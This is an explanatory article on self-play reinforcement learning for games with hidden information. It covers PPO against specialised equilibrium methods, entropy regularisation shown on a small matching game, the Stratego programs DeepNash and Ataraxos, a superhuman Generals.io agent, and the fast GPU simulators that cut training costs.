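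PPO and two other general policy-gradient methods performed best, with about equal results. One specialised method, which repeatedly trains new policies against mixtures of earlier ones, found perfect strategies in one game in some runs and did poorly in most others. The algorithm behind DeepNash came close to PPO in some cases but usually did worse.

The researchers don't claim to have settled the question. Four of the five games are very similar, and they tested only one version of each main specialised approach. Every run stopped after 10 million steps, although preliminary tests suggested that all the algorithms would have kept improving. A different range of settings might also have favoured the specialised methods. The result is strong evidence that earlier comparisons often used badly tuned versions of PPO, but weaker evidence that specialised methods have no advantage at larger scales.

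### Why self-play can miss the equilibrium

PPO's success in these tests needs explaining, because plain self-play has no general guarantee of reaching an equilibrium when information is hidden. The problem appears even in a very small game where two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins a point from the second if the choices match and loses a point to the second if they differ. Let *x* be the first player's probability of heads minus its probability of tails, and *y* the same for the second player. The first player then scores *xy* on average, and the second scores −*xy*. The equilibrium is *x* = *y* = 0, where both choose at random.

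If each player follows its own gradient with a step size of η, one update gives

$$x'=x+\eta y,\qquad y'=y-\eta x$$

Squaring and adding these shows how far the players now are from the equilibrium:

$$x'^2+y'^2=(1+\eta^2)\,(x^2+y^2)$$

The distance grows at every update, however small the step. With η = 0.1, the players spiral outward, and after 100 updates the distance is 1.6 times what it was at the start.

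An entropy bonus changes this. Near the equilibrium, a bonus with weight α shrinks *x* and *y* by a factor of about 1 − ηα at each update:

$$x'^2+y'^2=\left[(1-\eta\alpha)^2+\eta^2\right](x^2+y^2)$$

With α = 0.2, the factor in brackets is 0.97, so the players spiral inward, and after 100 updates the distance has fallen to 22% of its initial value. With α = 0.04, the factor is slightly above 1 and they still spiral outward. The bonus therefore has to be large enough relative to the step size. Rudolph and colleagues note that the settings that work in games like these use more entropy than researchers normally use in single-player problems, which may be why earlier tests of PPO failed.

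The bonus rewards randomness for its own sake, so in a game whose best strategy is not an even mix, the players settle on a strategy other than the best one. Researchers can correct for this by gradually reducing the bonus during training. Physics Today's *AI researchers solve game theory behind Stratego* describes another solution, used in DeepNash. The algorithm penalises departures from a reference policy, trains until the policy settles, and then makes the result the new reference. Repeating this moves the policy it settles on toward an equilibrium of the original game.

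Magnetic mirror descent, one of the three successful methods in Rudolph and colleagues' study, puts these ideas into a single formula:

$$\pi_{t+1}=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb E_{a\sim\pi}\left[q(a)\right]-\alpha\,\text{KL}(\pi,m)-\frac{1}{\eta}\,\text{KL}(\pi,\pi_t)$$

The first term favours actions with a high value *q*. The second keeps the policy close to a reference policy *m*, and works much like an entropy bonus if *m* gives every action the same probability. The third limits the size of the update. The rough counterparts in PPO are the surrogate objective, the entropy bonus and clipping, respectively.

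The resemblance explains why PPO might work, but it doesn't give PPO the same guarantee, because clipping doesn't enforce a limit on KL divergence and convergence proofs don't cover large neural networks trained on noisy samples. For policy gradients more generally, Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2024) gave the first proof that a policy-gradient method in self-play reaches an equilibrium of the regularised game, in *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence*. Their guarantee applies to the best policy produced during training, which may not be the last one.

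OpenAI Five's entropy bonus and pool of past opponents may likewise have helped to damp cycles, but OpenAI published no test of this.

### Stratego and the value of search

In Stratego, each player arranges 40 pieces that the opponent can't identify until they fight, and good play depends heavily on bluffing. Google DeepMind (2022) reported that its program DeepNash reached the top three of the all-time rankings on Gravon, the largest online Stratego platform. DeepNash did not look ahead during play, because the number of possible hidden arrangements made the usual tree search impractical.

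Ataraxos, a Stratego program, achieved much more for much less money. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) put its cost at a few thousand dollars in *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search*. They evaluated it against Pim Niemeijer, who has won four world championships and spent over 600 weeks ranked first. According to the developers' page *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*, Ataraxos won 15 games, lost one and drew four. If the two had been evenly matched, Ataraxos would win at least 15 of the 16 decisive games in about one of every 3,900 series.

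According to the page, Ataraxos played a fixed strategy in all 20 games, and Niemeijer knew this and could look for weaknesses. OpenAI Five faced a similar test in its public Arena, where one team learned to beat it repeatedly. Niemeijer found no such weakness in Ataraxos, but 20 games are too few to rule one out, especially since later work found one in superhuman Go programs.

The Stratego system Ataraxos first learned a policy from 163 million games of self-play, according to Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026), which quotes a report by Ars Technica. A second network then learned to estimate the identities of the opponent's hidden pieces from how they had moved. Before each move, Ataraxos draws several plausible arrangements of those pieces from this network, looks ahead from each and compares the results. This avoids considering every possible arrangement, which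 had made search impractical.

Search improves decisions in the current position, including positions that were rare in training. OpenAI Five did not search during a game, so its policy had to have learned a suitable response in advance, and it couldn't work out a reply to an unfamiliar plan such as split-pushing. Using Ataraxos's approach in Dota would be difficult, though, because looking ahead requires a copy of the game that runs much faster than the match.

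The match score measures the trained policy and the search together, so it doesn't show how strong the policy would be alone. Search can account for much of a program's strength. Zhang and Sandholm (2026) credit advances in search for the first superhuman program for Fog of War chess, a version in which players see only part of the board.

*見えない駒を読むAIが、Strategoの最強人類を崩した* (technews, 2026) reports that Ataraxos trained on 16 GPUs for a week, plus four GPUs for four days for its second network, for a total of 128 GPU-days. DeepNash used 1,024 of Google's chips for two to three months, which the Ataraxos team valued at $3 million to $4.5 million in 2025 prices. Ataraxos also played about 34 times fewer games than DeepNash. Its developers wrote a simulator that runs millions of moves per second on GPUs, and they made large changes to the policy early in training and small ones later.

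Zewe (2026), in *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego*, reports that the system also beat top human players in other games with different rules, so the result is less likely to depend on some peculiarity of Stratego. However, the work does not independently confirm Rudolph and colleagues' hypothesis, because four researchers took part in both projects.

### Generals.io: PPO with fewer aids

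Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), a different group, ran a more independent test that is also closer to OpenAI Five. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, they studied whether PPO could work without the pool of past opponents and the hand-designed rewards that OpenAI used. Their agent played only against its current self and received +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

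In Generals.io, each player starts with one base, called a general, and wins by capturing the other's. Territory and captured castles produce troops, so small leads compound, as in Dota. Players see only the squares near their own territory, plus a scoreboard with each side's total land and army. Self-play games average about 730 turns.

Straka and colleagues froze the trained agent and entered it on the public Generals.io ladder for two months. It ranked first in all ten weekly standings and won 82.5% of its 1,147 rated games. Against players rated 100 or higher, a level very few humans reach, it won 70%. It beat the two highest-rated humans 189–67 and 32–18. Both players knew they were facing a bot, according to Straka's walkthrough, *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning* (2026).

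This is in one respect better evidence than OpenAI had for its agent, because a player whom the community considers the best ever had 256 games to find a reliable way to win and still lost about three-quarters of them. But a quarter is a lot of games for a superhuman agent to lose. Straka notes that others soon built on the published code, and that the agent was second on the ladder by the time of the walkthrough.

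A comparison with Straka's previous agent suggests that a faster simulator made the simpler method possible. The previous agent began by imitating 16,320 games by strong players. Ordinary self-play then took it into the top 100, but it always converged on an extremely aggressive style that good defenders could beat. Adding a shaped reward and a pool of three past versions brought it into the top 25. Straka later concluded that these techniques were all ways of coping with a simulator that was too slow to supply enough experience. The new agent, trained on a simulator thousands of times faster, needed none of them. The network also changed between the two projects, so the faster simulator is not the only possible explanation.

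Straka and colleagues tested the shaped reward with four runs for each kind of reward. After 24 hours, the agents with shaped rewards led by 150 Elo points, equivalent to winning about 70% of games. After 48 hours, the lead was down to 90 points, or about 63%, and the team suspects it would keep shrinking. The walkthrough, however, describes a test in which shaping slowed early learning and then made training unstable, so the benefit seems to depend on the details. In both accounts, rewarding only wins and losses was eventually enough to train a superhuman agent, which OpenAI's smaller win-or-lose test could not show.

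Average Joe learned without shaped rewards or human games, but it still relied on human design, partly to help it explore. When the two generals start at least 17 steps apart, as the rules require, an untrained agent almost never captures one, so it has little to learn from. The researchers began with generals two to six steps apart and increased the distance in five stages, moving on once the agent won 60% of its games against random play. OpenAI's randomisation of Roshan's health worked in a similar way. The researchers also chose by hand which facts about earlier turns the network would remember.

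Two additions to PPO that needed little extra computation also helped. One was to play with a moving average of the network's parameters over roughly the last 1,000 updates. After the early stages, the averaged network beat the latest one at every checkpoint in all three large runs, by an average of 65 Elo points, or about a 59% win rate. Straka and colleagues suggest that the average retains skills against opponents that the latest version no longer meets. If so, averaging provides some of the benefit of training against past opponents, as OpenAI did, with almost no extra computation, though the researchers didn't train a version with past opponents for comparison.

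The other addition was to train on only the quarter of the data with the largest advantages, positive or negative. Many positions come from games that are already decided, where the agent's actions barely matter. Skipping them didn't reduce the amount of play the agent needed, but it halved the time per update. After 24 hours, agents trained on part of the data were 150 to 250 Elo points ahead of those trained on all of it.

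Straka used a discount factor of exactly 1, so that a win counted equally whenever it came. With a lower value, a losing agent stalled to postpone its penalty instead of gambling on a comeback, and a winning one took risks to finish sooner. OpenAI Five's discounting created the same incentives. Straka also found that a λ of 0.7 in GAE did better than 0.9 for the first 70 hours and worse afterwards, which is another reason not to choose settings for a long run based on a short one. Like OpenAI, he used each batch once.

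### What has become cheap

Average Joe trained for about 260 billion time steps, a fortieth of OpenAI Five's total. It trained for seven days on four GPUs, at roughly 430,000 steps per second. OpenAI's June 2018 system played about 490,000 steps per second on 128,000 processor cores and 256 GPUs. A Dota time step is far more complicated, and OpenAI's network controlled ten heroes at each one, but the comparison shows that self-play at this rate can now run on much less hardware.

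Most of the saving came from the simulator. Straka and colleagues rewrote the game so that a GPU can run thousands of copies in parallel. On the same processor, the new code ran 78 times as fast as the old, and moving it to a GPU made it about 60 times faster again, reaching 42.8 million turns per second. Training used only a small part of that capacity because the neural network had become the bottleneck, whereas in Dota running the game took a large share of the compute.

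The same approach works outside games. In 2025, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple used PPO and self-play to train a driving policy over 1.6 billion simulated kilometres, with cars sharing the road with copies of themselves. The policy set new records on three driving benchmarks without using any human driving data. One machine with eight GPUs produced 42 years of driving experience per hour, compared with about 37 years per hour for OpenAI's June 2018 system if each hero's experience counts separately. However, a road is a much simpler environment than a Dota map, and records set in simulation do not show that the policy would be safe in real traffic.

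Individuals can now train agents for commercial strategy games, though the results don't match those above. Voss (2026), in *Warcraft III AI Beaten by Self-Play RL on One Desktop*, reports that the Reddit user ToraxXx trained an agent for Warcraft III on a single desktop. It wins 90% of its games against the hardest built-in opponent, which sees the whole map and collects double the normal income. Even with these advantages, that opponent is much weaker than a professional. Voss describes the method as self-play, but also says that training adjusted the built-in opponent's income to keep the agent's win rate near 50%, so it's unclear how much of the agent's experience came from games against itself.

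Pluto, released as a test version in 2026, plays StarCraft: Brood War, the predecessor of StarCraft II. One network trained by self-play controls all three factions, from managing the economy to moving individual units. It makes a decision every six frames and runs on an ordinary gaming GPU. A separate statistical rule picks the opening based on what has worked against the same opponent, so Pluto can adapt between games in a way OpenAI Five couldn't. The project page doesn't give the algorithm, training cost or win rates, so Pluto provides little evidence yet about how PPO compares with other methods.

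Self-play therefore now takes little compute where developers can make the game run quickly. They have to be very careful, because an agent will learn whatever mistakes the simulator contains. Straka and colleagues wrote 145 tests and replayed 10,000 human games to confirm that every square matched the original game on every turn. According to Voss, ToraxXx also credited faster simulation, possibly with help from AI coding agents.

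Dota 2 would be a much larger job to rebuild for GPUs, because its rules are far longer and change constantly. Average Joe also played only one-on-one games, and its developers have left team games for later. A team that wanted to repeat OpenAI Five on a few GPUs would first have to rebuild most of Dota 2 to run on them, or find a method that learns from much less play.
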